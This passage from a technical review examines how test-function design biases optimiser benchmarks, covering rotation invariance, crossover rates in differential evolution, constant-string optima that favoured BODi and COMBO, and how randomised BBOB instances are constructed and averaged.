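| Rosenbrock | 5 to 10 times slower |
| Sum of different powers, from $x^2$ to $x^4$ | About 500 times slower |
| Rastrigin, 10 variables, 100 particles | Success rate falls from 71 per cent to about 1 per cent |

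Rosenbrock is not separable even in its original form, because each variable interacts with its neighbours. The particle swarm still benefited from the original orientation, so counting the separable functions in a test set understates how many functions give an advantage to algorithms that depend on the coordinate axes. The result on Rastrigin surprised Hansen and colleagues, who had thought that lining up with a single axis would not be enough for the swarm to solve it.

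CMA-ES learns the direction of a valley by estimating how the variables vary together. *MMES* (2022) proposes an evolution strategy for large problems and compares it with sep-CMA, a simplified version of CMA-ES that ignores these relations. For 1,000 variables, sep-CMA learns 1,000 variances, while a full covariance matrix has 500,500 different entries. Sep-CMA performed well on most of the paper's unrotated problems but failed to converge on any of the rotated ones.

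Methods from mathematical programming can also depend on the axes. Auger and colleagues tested BFGS, which follows slopes estimated one coordinate at a time, and NEWUOA, which fits a quadratic model to evaluated points. Rotation strongly affected BFGS at condition numbers of a million or more. NEWUOA would be rotation-invariant with a complete model, but for 20 variables that requires 231 points, and the recommended version uses 41. Both were still about five times faster than CMA-ES on the rotated ellipsoid at moderate condition numbers, so a method that depends on the axes can be the better choice even on a rotated function.

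A rotation isolates the effect of the axes only if it leaves the optimum in place. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) rotated functions from the CEC 2017 suite by using $f(xM)$, where $M$ is a rotation matrix. This rotates each function about the origin, but the CEC 2017 functions have their optima elsewhere, so the optima move too. One hybrid, hHHO, became unstable on a rotated function with 50 variables. The paper attributes this to interactions between variables, but hHHO appears from its name to build on Harris hawks optimisation, so a bias towards the centre could also have contributed.

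### The crossover rate in differential evolution

In differential evolution, the crossover rate, $Cr$, controls how strongly the algorithm depends on the coordinate axes. It is the probability that a coordinate of the new candidate comes from the newly built point rather than from the existing member it may replace. Near 0, most candidates differ from that member in only one coordinate. At 1, the algorithm uses only its basic step, $x_1+F(x_2-x_3)$, which rotates with the population when the function is rotated. Price and colleagues rotated a ten-variable ellipsoid by various angles and found that the running time was independent of the angle only at $Cr=1$.

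Price and Storn had earlier found that every function in their large test sets was solvable with $Cr$ either below 0.2 or above 0.9. They did not understand this gap until they realised that the functions solvable with low values were the separable ones. In *Real-Parameter Optimization with Differential Evolution*, Ronkkonen, Kukkonen and Price chose 0.9 for the CEC 2005 competition, where only two of the 25 functions were separable. Even at this high setting, rotation raised their mean error on the shifted Rastrigin function from 0.96 to 12.5, with 10 variables and 100,000 evaluations.

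The rule that low crossover rates suit separable functions and high rates suit the rest does not always hold. Montgomery and Chen, in *An Analysis of the Operation of Differential Evolution*, tried seven crossover rates on shifted functions with up to 1,000 variables. Shifted Rastrigin is separable, so low rates should suit it. With 500 variables, the final values deviated from the optimum by 177 per cent at $Cr=0$, 1,465 per cent at 0.5 and 239 per cent at 0.9. With 1,000 variables, the figures were 1,282, 3,346 and 688 per cent, so the high rate did best. Montgomery and Chen explain that low rates give small, steady improvements, while high rates produce larger moves that succeed less often but gain more. A search in small steps may run out of evaluations with 1,000 variables.

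Full rotation invariance at $Cr=1$ also has a cost. Iorio and Li (2008), in *Improving the Performance and Scalability of Differential Evolution*, count the different candidates that a population of $N$ members can produce from one base point:

$$(N-1)(N-2)\,(2^n-1)$$

Without crossover ($Cr=1$), the last factor disappears. Four members in two dimensions can then produce 6 candidates instead of 18, and with 30 variables the number falls by a factor of about a billion. The search can stagnate when none of these few candidates is an improvement. In Montgomery and Chen's runs, $Cr=1$ was usually the worst setting by far.

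Caraffini and Neri (2019), in *A study on rotation invariance in differential evolution*, found that a rotation-invariant version of the basic step could not compete with standard differential evolution. A standard version with crossover performed best on average, on both rotated and unrotated functions. A rotation-invariant algorithm performs the same in every orientation, but it may perform poorly in all of them. Hansen and colleagues also consider rotation invariance insufficient by itself, because an algorithm must adapt quickly to the shape of a narrow valley.

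### Whether to exploit the axes

An algorithm that exploits separability does better when the function is aligned with the axes, so it cannot also be rotation-invariant, which would require it to do equally well in every orientation. Designers therefore have to decide whether the axes of the problems they care about carry useful information.

Hansen and colleagues favour invariance because it makes results more predictive. If an algorithm is rotation-invariant, a result on one ellipsoid holds for every orientation of that ellipsoid, provided the starting points are rotated with it. A result that depends on the axes applies only to problems with the same alignment. Price and colleagues add that users rarely know the best orientation in advance. The effect sizes also support the case for invariance, since the particle swarm was slightly ahead of CMA-ES on aligned ellipsoids but far behind on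 rotated, ill-conditioned ones.

One argument for exploiting the axes is that the variables in real problems have their own meanings. A designer chooses a wall thickness and an oven temperature, and a rotated coordinate that mixes millimetres with degrees has no natural interpretation. Units can also cause ill-conditioning that is aligned with the axes. Measuring a thickness in metres instead of millimetres multiplies the curvature in that variable by a million without creating any interaction. The particle swarm handles this easily because rescaling individual variables does not affect it. However, variables with their own meanings can still interact. On Ambrosini's concrete roof, the best height at one point presumably depends on the heights around it.

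Suites made mostly of separable functions give a misleading picture of difficulty, because they largely leave out the difficulty that interactions between variables add. A suite in which every function has a dense random rotation has the opposite defect, because every variable then interacts with every other. BBOB includes the ellipsoid in both separable and rotated forms, so its users can see how much an algorithm gains from alignment with the coordinate axes, which an average over all functions would hide.

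### What is known about real problems

Researchers disagree about how common separable problems are in practice. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019) says many large real problems are separable, while Montgomery and Chen say most real problems are not. They disagree partly because definitions differ. The 2019 paper calls a function separable if its variables form groups that do not affect each other, even if variables within a group interact. *High-dimensional Black-box Optimization via Divide and Approximate Conquer* (2016) similarly notes that in many real problems only some of the variables interact. Such problems are less separable than Rastrigin but more separable than a densely rotated function. These papers make general statements to support their methods, without counting how many real problems are separable.

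It is also unclear whether users can recognise a separable problem. Hansen and colleagues think a little knowledge of the subject is usually enough. If so, users can split up separable problems themselves, leaving black-box optimisers mostly with problems whose variables interact. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) argues instead that users of a black-box function can hardly know in advance whether it is separable, and proposes a way to estimate this from the function itself.

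Competition results are more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Novák, Bezděk and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)*, argue that dense rotations in the 2014 suite pushed out genetic algorithms and particle swarms and favoured differential evolution, especially L-SHADE, which can learn crossover rates near 1. Most functions in the 2005 suite were already non-separable, so rotation was not new in 2014 and is unlikely to be the whole explanation. L-SHADE's other improvements, such as its shrinking population, probably mattered as well.

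The 2011 competition used 22 real-world problems instead of artificial functions, and a genetic algorithm won it. Novák and colleagues take this as a sign that the later dominance of differential evolution partly reflects the design of the test suites. They also cite Piotrowski, who found a negative correlation between algorithms' performance on the CEC 2020 functions and on the 2011 problems. Neither result isolates the effect of axis alignment. The 2011 set included discrete variables and constraints, which may have suited the genetic algorithm. Methods based at least partly on differential evolution also took the next seven places. The CEC 2020 competition allowed large evaluation budgets, so its winners may do badly on the 2011 problems because they are tuned for long runs.

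## Bit strings and categories: optima of all ones or all zeros

Many design decisions have no numerical scale, such as whether a building has external shutters or whether a wall is brick, timber or concrete. Optimisers for such problems search strings of bits or categories. These strings have no centre for an optimiser to favour, but many of the test problems share another regularity, which is that the best string repeats a single value throughout.

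The simplest example is OneMax, which counts the ones in a string of $n$ bits:

$$\text{OneMax}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

Higher values are better in OneMax, and the optimum is the string of all ones. A program that submits only that string solves OneMax in one evaluation at any length, just as the midpoint program solves Sphere. On 100 bits, random search would need about $10^{30}$ evaluations on average.

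### Flipping and reordering the bits

*IOHprofiler* (Doerr, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes benchmarking software that can hide such an optimum with two transformations. The first is XOR ($\oplus$) with a fixed random string $z$, which flips every bit where $z$ has a one. The second reorders the positions using a fixed random permutation $\sigma$. The optimiser submits $x$ and receives $f(\sigma(x\oplus z))$.

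The example in the table uses five bits, with $z=01101$ and a permutation that puts the positions in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. Reordering the bits does not change OneMax, so the table also includes LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero.

| Submitted string | After XOR | OneMax | After reordering | LeadingOnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 10010 | 2 | 00110 | 0 |
| 11010 | 10111 | 4 | 11110 | 4 |
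| 10010 | 11111 | 5 | 11111 | 5 |

The optimum is now at 10010, so the all-ones program scores 2 out of 5 on OneMax. Without reordering, the second string would have a LeadingOnes value of 1.

Both transformations preserve the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. The first two strings in the table differ in two positions before and after each step. A search that flips one bit at a time therefore faces the same problem in every version. Every string also maps to a string in the domain, whereas shifting a function in a continuous box can push part of it outside the box.

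For variables with more than two categories, the counterpart of XOR is to shuffle the category labels of each variable.

XOR hides the location of the optimum but not the type of function. A program written for OneMax can evaluate the all-zeros string, then each of the $n$ strings with a single one, and find the correct bit at each position by comparing each result with the first. That takes $n+1$ evaluations, plus one to submit the answer. According to *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015), the best possible algorithm needs on the order of $n/\log n$ evaluations.

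*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) defines the difficulty of a class of functions as the expected number of evaluations the best algorithm needs on the worst function in the class. If the class contains only the original OneMax, the difficulty is 1. OneMax is a meaningful test only as part of a class with many possible optima.

### Unbiased algorithms

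The general theoretical model of black-box search allowed any algorithm, including specialised ones like the one above. Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, noted that the resulting lower bounds were often too low for popular search methods to reach. They proposed a narrower model in which an algorithm may create new strings only with unbiased operators.

An unbiased operator treats both bit values alike and all positions alike, as *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) explains. If $P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)$ is the probability of producing the string $y$ from parents $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the condition is

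$$P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=P\big(T(y)\mid T(x_1),\dots,T(x_k)\big)$$

for every transformation $T$ made of an XOR and a reordering. For an operator without parents, this forces a uniformly random choice, so an unbiased algorithm cannot start with all ones.

Flipping each bit with probability $1/n$ is unbiased, but setting a randomly chosen bit to 1 favours ones. One-point crossover, which joins the beginning of one parent to the end of the other, treats the bit values alike but not the positions, since neighbouring bits tend to stay together. XORing the bit strings with a fixed string would therefore not affect it, but reordering the bits could.

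An algorithm that uses only unbiased operators, and otherwise relies only on function values, has the same distribution of results on OneMax as on every transformed version of it. According to Doerr's survey, the best unbiased algorithm whose operators use one parent needs roughly $n\ln n$ evaluations on OneMax, or somewhat under 460 for 100 bits.

### Bayesian optimisers on relocated optima

Bayesian optimisation is designed for functions so slow or expensive to evaluate that only a few hundred evaluations are practical. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the value at any untried point and estimates how uncertain the prediction is, and the optimiser uses both to choose the next point. The predictions depend on the kernel, a formula for how similar two points are, because the model predicts similar values for similar points.

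*Bounce* (Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek, 2023) tested leading methods of this kind on seven published benchmarks, then moved each optimum and tested the methods again. To move the optima, the paper flipped each bit variable with probability 0.5, which is equivalent to XOR with a random string, and shuffled the labels of categorical variables. Each benchmark was randomised once, and all methods and runs used the same randomised version. Most runs had 200 evaluations, and results were averaged over 50 runs per method, or 20 for BODi because it uses a lot of memory.

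BODi did worse on five of the seven benchmarks after the change, and another method, COMBO, on one.

| Benchmark | Variables | Constant strings in the published version | BODi after the optimum moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley53 | 50 bits, 3 continuous | All zeros is optimal | Much worse |
| MaxSAT60 | 60 bits | All zeros is optimal | Much worse |
| PestControl | 25 variables with 5 categories | All fives is close to the best found | Much worse |
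| ClusterExpansion | 125 bits | No known advantage | Worse |
| SVM | 50 bits, 3 continuous | All ones is good | Slightly worse |
| Contamination | 25 bits | Not reported | Still level with the best methods |
| LABS | 50 bits | Very poor | Little change |

Several of these regularities are by-products of how researchers built the benchmarks. Ackley53 is the Ackley function with 50 of its variables restricted to 0 or 1. The function's ripples vanish at those values, so for given values of the three continuous variables, the result depends only on how many bits are ones. Over the bits, the problem is essentially OneMax with zeros as the good value. In SVM, each bit decides whether a prediction model uses one of 50 input features. The benchmark's designers had already selected those features for their importance, so using all of them works well.

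The optimum of MaxSAT60 is all zeros because of routine preprocessing. The problem has 60 clauses with a weight of 1, each requiring one variable to be 1, and 638 clauses with a weight of 61, each requiring at least one of two variables to be 0. The aim is to maximise the total weight of the satisfied clauses, which normally means setting as many variables to 1 as the heavy clauses permit. But researchers standardised the weights to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which gives the light clauses a weight of about −3.3 and the heavy ones about 0.3. Setting a variable to 1 therefore satisfies a clause with negative weight, which lowers the total, and never helps to satisfy a heavy clause.

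Changing any variable from 1 to 0 therefore improves the result, whatever the values of the others. A program that flips each bit once and keeps the improvements finds the optimum in at most 61 evaluations. Moving the optimum at random removes the advantage of guessing all zeros, but the problem remains easy because the same program works just as well.

LABS serves as a control because a preference for constant strings should not help on it. The task is to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. At length 50, a constant sequence has the worst score, 0.03, and the best sequence scores 8.17. BODi was not noticeably sensitive to the change on this problem.

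### How BODi comes to favour constant strings

Deshwal, Ament and colleagues (2023) introduced BODi in *Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Combinatorial Spaces via Dictionary-based Embeddings*. Before each evaluation, BODi draws a new dictionary of 128 reference strings and represents every candidate by its Hamming distances to them. The Gaussian process takes these distances as input instead of the original bits.

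To generate a reference string, BODi picks a number $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then sets each bit to 1 with probability $\theta$. Deshwal and colleagues wanted a mixture of strings with few and many ones, because a dictionary of ordinary random strings predicted poorly on MaxSAT60. But when $\theta$ is close to 0 or 1, the string is often constant. For $D$ bits, the probability of a constant string is

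$$\int_0^1\left(\theta^D+(1-\theta)^D\right)d\theta=\frac{2}{D+1}$$

With 60 bits and 128 strings, the probability that the dictionary contains at least one constant string is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{61}\right)^{128}\approx 0.986$$

The dictionary contains the all-zeros string with a probability of about 88 per cent. The distance from a candidate to that string is the number of ones in the candidate, which is exactly the information the model needs on Ackley53. After a random XOR, the useful reference string would be the new optimum, but the closest string in the dictionary typically differs from it in about 20 of 60 bits.

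Papenmeier and colleagues prove the formula for the dictionary, but they only hypothesise that the constant strings cause BODi's good results, and they did not test BODi with those strings removed. Their hypothesis fits most of the benchmarks. It also fits Deshwal and colleagues' finding that the fitted model on MaxSAT60 relied mainly on four of the 128 reference strings, although Deshwal and colleagues don't identify the four. It fits ClusterExpansion less well, because that benchmark's optimum has no known pattern. On the published version of ClusterExpansion, BODi quickly jumped to a moderately good solution and then stalled, so a constant or nearly constant string may be moderately good there.

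BODi also kept some of its strength. On MaxSAT60 it ranked first on the published version and second, behind Bounce, on the randomised one.

PestControl requires a different explanation. The task is to choose one of five actions at each of 25 stations. The best solution found was 24 fives followed by a one, with a cost of 12.07, compared with 12.57 for all fives. With five categories, a given dictionary has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing all fives. Papenmeier and colleagues found a rounding error in BODi's code that favours category 5. For each reference string, the program draws five random shares, rounds the first four down to whole numbers of positions, and gives all the remaining positions to category 5. If the shares call for 5.75, 4.75, 3.75, 5.25 and 5.5 positions, the program assigns 5, 4, 3, 5 and 8. On average, category 5 fills 27.8 per cent of positions, and each of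 the others fills about 18 per cent.

### COMBO's ordered categories

*Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization using the Graph Cartesian Product* (2019) introduced COMBO, which represents each variable as a graph with its possible values as nodes. Its kernel treats values as more similar if they are closer in the graph. The categories of an unordered variable, such as brick, timber and concrete, should all be directly connected, because no two are closer than any other two. Papenmeier and colleagues found that the code for PestControl instead connected the five categories in a row, as if they were ordered.

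COMBO chose categories 1 and 5, which lie at the ends of the row, too often, whether or not the labels were shuffled. The best solution found for the published version uses only those two categories. With shuffled labels, COMBO was about as inefficient as random search.

The error cannot affect bits, because two values in a row are directly connected anyway. This explains why COMBO got worse only on PestControl, the one benchmark with more than two categories. Papenmeier and colleagues say the error is at least part of the cause.

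### Bounce's own preference

Papenmeier and colleagues developed Bounce as a more reliable alternative, so they had an interest in the comparison. Bounce could easily have had a similar bias. It starts by sorting the variables into a few groups and giving every variable in a group the same value, then splits the groups as the search proceeds. Without a safeguard, its earliest candidates would include all zeros and all ones. Bounce therefore assigns each bit a random sign and shuffles the categories before grouping the variables, which in effect randomises the problem.

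When Papenmeier and colleagues removed this safeguard, Bounce outperformed BODi on the published benchmarks. They warn that these results don't represent performance on arbitrary real problems. They add that a user who knows good solutions have long runs of equal values can reasonably exploit this. Such knowledge would be legitimate in SVM, for example, if the user had preselected the features. The published comparisons had instead credited the advantage to a better general-purpose model.

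### Later tests of the kernels

The first comparison could not show whether BODi's kernel or another part of the program was responsible. In *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) changed only the optimiser's kernel. BODi's kernel again did significantly worse after the optima moved, so the sensitivity comes from the kernel.

Doumont and colleagues found the same weakness in BOSS, a method whose kernel compares strings by counting shared subsequences. The pair 1, 1 occurs six times in the string 1, 1, 1, 1, while the pair 1, 2 occurs only once in 2, 1, 2, 1. They suspect that strings with repeated values therefore get too many matches. In support, they report that BOSS's kernel did clearly worse on five 20-variable functions after they moved the optima away from strings that repeat a single value. They regard applying the kernel to such problems as misuse, since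 it was designed for real strings, such as genetic sequences, where order and repetition carry meaning.

Kernels based only on Hamming distance were unaffected. COMBO's kernel belongs to this group when all the categories are directly connected, as its designers intended. If every variable has the same number of categories and the same weight, the similarity of two strings under this kernel is proportional to

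$$\rho^{\,h(x,x')}$$

where $h$ is their Hamming distance and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. Flipping bits, shuffling labels or reordering positions leaves $h$ unchanged, so the kernel has the same symmetry that Lehre and Witt require of operators. COMBO's kernel performed equally well on both versions of PestControl in these tests, which strengthens the case that the coding error caused its earlier failure.

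Moving the optimum had no clear effect on either BODi's or BOSS's kernel in four further tasks, drawn from antibody design, RNA folding and logic circuit design. The kernels' preference for repeated values therefore seems to do harm mainly by making comparisons misleading on benchmarks that reward it.

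## How randomised instances are built and why they work

The random bit flips and label shuffles that exposed BODi are special cases of a general construction. In *IOHexperimenter* (2021), which describes a benchmarking tool, de Nobel, Ye and colleagues define an instance as

$$F=T_y\circ f\circ T_x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad F(x)=T_y\big(f(T_x(x))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the base function, such as Sphere or OneMax. $T_x$ changes the submitted point before $f$ evaluates it, and $T_y$ changes the resulting value before the optimiser receives it. The optimiser has access only to $x$ and $F(x)$.

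Both transformations must be reversible and map the set they act on onto itself, so that no point disappears and no two points merge. A shift does not map a box onto itself, so BBOB defines its functions everywhere and uses the box from −5 to 5 only to mark the region to search.

Each transformation can be a chain of simpler ones. *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites* (Brockhoff, Tušar and colleagues, 2016) describes a BBOB function as a raw function, usually the simplest of its kind, with one chain acting on the input point and another on the function value. The random parts of both chains depend on an integer, the instance number. Anyone who asks for instance 7 of function 15 with 10 variables gets the same function, so other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. Any positive integer works, so there is no limit on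 the number of instances.

### Building an instance of Rastrigin

BBOB's rotated Rastrigin function, number 15 in the suite, uses every kind of step. *Function definitions* gives it as

$$F(x)=f\big(R\,\Lambda\,Q\;A(O(R(x-x^*)))\big)+F^*$$

where $f$ is the ordinary Rastrigin function. The steps below build a two-variable instance, with made-up numbers in place of the generator's.

**Location.** For this function, the generator draws each coordinate of the optimum $x^*$ uniformly at random between −4 and 4. Suppose it draws (−1.2, −3.4).

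**Rotation.** The generator fills a matrix with random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and turns its columns into perpendicular arrows of length 1, a procedure called Gram–Schmidt. Suppose the columns are (0.9, 1.2) and (−1.0, 0.5). The first has length 1.5, so dividing by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The second overlaps with this direction by −0.2. Removing the overlap leaves (−0.88, 0.66), which has length 1.1 and becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The result is

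$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The bell-shaped distribution is the same in every direction, so every orientation is equally likely. A second draw gives another rotation, such as $Q$ with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

**Irregularity.** The function $O$ makes each coordinate wobble slightly:

$$O(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)\,\exp\big(\hat u+0.049\,(\sin c_1\hat u+\sin c_2\hat u)\big),\qquad \hat u=\ln|u|$$

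The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 10 and 7.9 for positive $u$, and 5.5 and 3.1 for negative $u$. Zero maps to zero. The wobble never changes a coordinate by more than about 10 per cent. Because it depends on the logarithm of the distance, it continues at every scale, however close an optimiser gets to the optimum.

**Asymmetry.** The function $A$ leaves negative coordinates alone and raises each positive one to a power:

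$$u_i\;\to\;u_i^{\,1+\beta\frac{i-1}{n-1}\sqrt{u_i}}$$

For this function, $\beta$ is 0.2. The first coordinate never changes, and the last changes most. The function now differs on the two sides of the optimum, so a population spread evenly around it no longer has evenly spread function values.

The scaling matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies coordinate $i$ by $10^{\frac{i-1}{2(n-1)}}$. With two variables, the factors are 1 and $\sqrt{10}$, which gives a condition number of about 10.

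The generator draws the optimal value, $F^*$, from a Cauchy distribution with a median of zero, which produces many extreme values. About half the draws fall between −100 and 100. The generator rounds each draw to two decimals and limits it to between −1,000 and 1,000. This limit changes about 6 per cent of draws. For example, $F^*$ might be 37.25.

The table follows the midpoint of the box, (0, 0), through the finished instance.

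| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the optimum | (1.20, 3.40) |
| Rotate with $R$ | (−2.00, 3.00) |
| Add irregularity | (−2.02, 2.95) |
| Add asymmetry | (−2.02, 4.28) |
| Rotate with $Q$ | (0.95, 4.64) |
| Scale the axes | (0.95, 14.67) |
| Rotate with $R$ again | (−11.17, 9.57) |
| Evaluate Rastrigin | 240.4 |
| Add the optimal value | 277.6 |

The midpoint has an error of 240.4 on this instance, compared with 0 on the ordinary Rastrigin function. At (−1.2, −3.4), the subtraction gives (0, 0), the later steps leave that point unchanged, and the function returns 37.25.

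Most of the simple rules that solve the classic version fail on this instance. The optimum has unequal coordinates, so it does not lie on the main diagonal. The local minima no longer form a regular grid at whole-number coordinates, and searching one variable at a time fails because of the rotations. A program also cannot tell that it has found the optimum by checking for a value of 0.

Some BBOB functions skip some of these steps. Sphere gets only a new location and a new optimal value, and the suite deliberately leaves its five separable functions unrotated. Very large problems need a construction that takes less computation, because a full rotation matrix for 1,000 variables has a million entries. BBOB's large-scale version replaces this matrix with small rotations of groups of variables, combined with random reorderings, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

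### Why one result can hold for a whole family

Suppose differential evolution is minimising $x^2$ and has members at 1, 5 and 3. With a scale factor of 0.5, it builds the candidate $1+0.5\,(5-3)=2$, where $x^2$ is 4.

Shifting the function 10 units to the right gives $(x-10)^2$, and shifting the members with it gives 11, 15 and 13. The new candidate is $11+0.5\,(15-13)=12$, where the value is again 4. The algorithm receives the same values as before, so it keeps and discards the corresponding members. The next generation, and every one after it, is therefore the original shifted 10 units to the right.

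The same reasoning covers other transformations. If an invariant optimiser evaluates the points $y_1,y_2,\dots$ on $f$, it evaluates $T_x^{-1}(y_1),T_x^{-1}(y_2),\dots$ on the transformed function, where $T_x^{-1}$ reverses $T_x$. The values agree at every step because

$$f\big(T_x(T_x^{-1}(y_k))\big)=f(y_k)$$

For a shift, the two runs match exactly if they use the same random numbers. For a rotation, individual runs of an optimiser such as CMA-ES usually differ, but the distribution of results is the same.

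An optimiser that halves its coordinates obtains different values on the two functions after the first step. On the original function it moves from 1 to 0.5 and obtains 0.25. On the shifted function it moves from 11 to 5.5 and obtains 20.25.

Transformations of the function value work in a similar way. Hansen and colleagues point out that particle swarm optimisation uses function values only to decide which of two points is better. Adding 37.25 to every value, or making any other change that preserves their order, therefore does not affect its run. It does affect a genetic algorithm that picks parents in proportion to their function values, because adding a large constant gives all parents almost the same chance of being picked.

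A result for an invariant optimiser covers every member of the family, including those nobody has tested. Hansen and colleagues suspect that an invariance is more valuable the more free parameters its transformation has. With 30 variables, a shift has 30 free parameters and a rotation has 435, so a result that holds for all rotations covers a much larger family than one that holds for all shifts.

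Random instances are most useful for optimisers that are not invariant. The performance of such an optimiser varies across the family, and a single test function may happen to be its best case. If $p(T)$ is its expected error on the instance produced by the transformation $T$, the average over $m$ random instances,

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p(T_j)$$

estimates its expected error on the family. The program that evaluates only the midpoint shows the difference. On the classic Sphere function with 30 variables its error is 0. If each coordinate of the optimum is uniform between −4 and 4, its expected error is $30\times 16/3=160$, and the probability of hitting the optimum exactly is zero.

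Averaging over randomised instances removes the advantage of exploiting a regularity only if the transformations vary that regularity. If every shift moves all coordinates by the same amount, as in Kůdela's test, an algorithm that favours equal coordinates has the same advantage on every instance.

### The role of the starting points

The argument holds only if the starting points move with the function, as they did in the example with differential evolution. In practical tests, the optimiser usually starts with points spread evenly over the same box for every instance, so their positions relative to the optimum change from one instance to the next. Rotations cause a similar mismatch, since the starting points would have to fill a tilted box to match the rotated function. The bounds and the rule for repairing points that cross them also stay the same across instances.

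Hansen and colleagues conclude that an invariant algorithm must also be adaptive. It must quickly turn a poorly placed or badly shaped starting population into a suitable one, so that the start soon stops mattering. They call adaptivity the practical counterpart of invariance. A program that always samples from one fixed distribution would technically be invariant if someone moved that distribution along with the function, but it would be useless because it never adjusts its sampling in response to the results.

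Random instances average out any remaining dependence on the starting point. The optimum's position in the box changes between instances, so the average includes both lucky and unlucky starts. With one fixed instance, an optimiser that always starts from the same favourable point has that advantage in every run, and repeating the test does not remove it.

### Fifteen instances or one

Brockhoff and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 instances of each BBOB function. Entrants in the yearly BBOB workshops submitted results for 15, according to *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017). Instances 1 to 5 appeared every year, which makes results from different years comparable. The other ten changed, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to the suite.

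A second reason to test on several instances is that some optimisers use no random numbers. Such an optimiser repeats the same run every time on a fixed function, so the average and spread of its results are meaningless. Running it on different instances produces varied results that one can compare with those of randomised optimisers.

BBOB experiments usually have one run on each instance, and the 2017 paper objects to what happens next. Researchers pool the runs to calculate the expected running time, which is the total number of evaluations in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Suppose ten runs succeed after 1,000 evaluations each and five give up after 10,000. The expected running time is

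$$\frac{10\times 1{,}000+5\times 10{,}000}{10}=6{,}000$$

This figure is meant to predict how long the optimiser takes when restarted after every failure. The prediction is right if the optimiser fails one time in three on every instance, but badly wrong if it always succeeds on ten instances and always fails on the other five, where restarting never helps. One run per instance cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper therefore recommends at least five to ten runs on each instance, with each instance evaluated separately.

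The CEC suites instead use a fixed shift and rotation for each problem. Novák and colleagues give the transformation as $y=M(x-o)$, where $o$ is the shift vector and $M$ the rotation matrix. For the 2021 problems, opfunu, a Python library of test functions, loads both from stored data and records $o$ as the location of the optimum. On the competition's page, *Special Session & Competition on Single Objective Bound Constrained Optimization*, Suganthan directs entrants to the public software and data.

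Publishing the data makes results easy to reproduce, and honest entrants never read the optimum from the file. However, developers can run their program on the same few functions hundreds of times and keep every change that lowers the error. Some of these changes improve the search, but others, such as a repair rule that favours one bound, only suit the location of a particular function's optimum. Novák and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that progress between competitions sometimes came from overfitting to one year's suite.

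More runs do not solve this problem. Suppose that the logarithm of an optimiser's error has two sources of variation: how well the optimiser happens to suit an instance, with standard deviation $\sigma_I$, and luck within a run, with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $m$ instances and $r$ runs on each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m\,r}}$$

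The table gives this for $\sigma_I=\sigma_R=1$.

| Instances | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.26 |

Thirty runs on one instance, the number of runs used in the CEC 2021 competition, measure an algorithm's performance on that instance precisely but are a poor guide to its performance on the whole family. Fifteen runs, each on a different instance, are much more informative about the family. If only the average matters, adding instances also improves the estimate more than repeating runs does. For example, 30 instances with one run each do slightly better than 75 runs spread over 15 instances. Repeated runs are still necessary to separate the variation between instances from the variation between runs on the same instance.

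Tuning makes the difference larger. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings that are all equally good across the family, and each source of variation typically changes the error by a factor of two. The best of 100 random results lies about 2.5 standard errors from the mean. The winning setting will therefore appear to reduce the error about sixfold with 30 runs on one instance, but about 1.9-fold with one run on each of 15 instances. Both apparent improvements should disappear on new instances.

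BBOB's design only reduces this risk. Its instances are also public, so a developer can tune an algorithm on instances 1 to 5 as easily as on a CEC problem. But anyone can generate instances with other numbers and check whether the results hold on them.

### Switching the transformations on and off

The CEC 2021 competition used a design that makes it easier to tell why an optimiser does well. Each of its ten functions has eight versions, made by independently switching on or off a shift, a rotation and a constant added to the function value. The documentation for *cec2021* (2022), in the R package cecs, lists all eight, from "basic" to "bias_shift_rot". "Bias" here means the added constant and is unrelated to structural bias.

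The average ranks below, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), compare five simple optimisers on these versions with 20 variables. Teaching-learning-based optimisation is one of the methods that failed Kůdela's shift test. Gaining-sharing knowledge is a population-based method modelled on how people learn from each other.

| Optimiser | Original | Rotated | Shifted | Shifted and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
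| Grey wolf optimiser | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.70 | 4.60 |
| Teaching-learning-based optimisation | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Gaining-sharing knowledge | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Differential evolution | 3.30 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 3.70 | 3.90 | 2.55 | 3.15 |

The grey wolf optimiser falls from first place to last when only the shift is applied. Rotation alone also moves it out of first place, but the shift causes most of its decline. Particle swarm optimisation ranks worse on average when the shifted functions are also rotated, as expected from its dependence on the axes. Adding the constant does not change any of the five average ranks.

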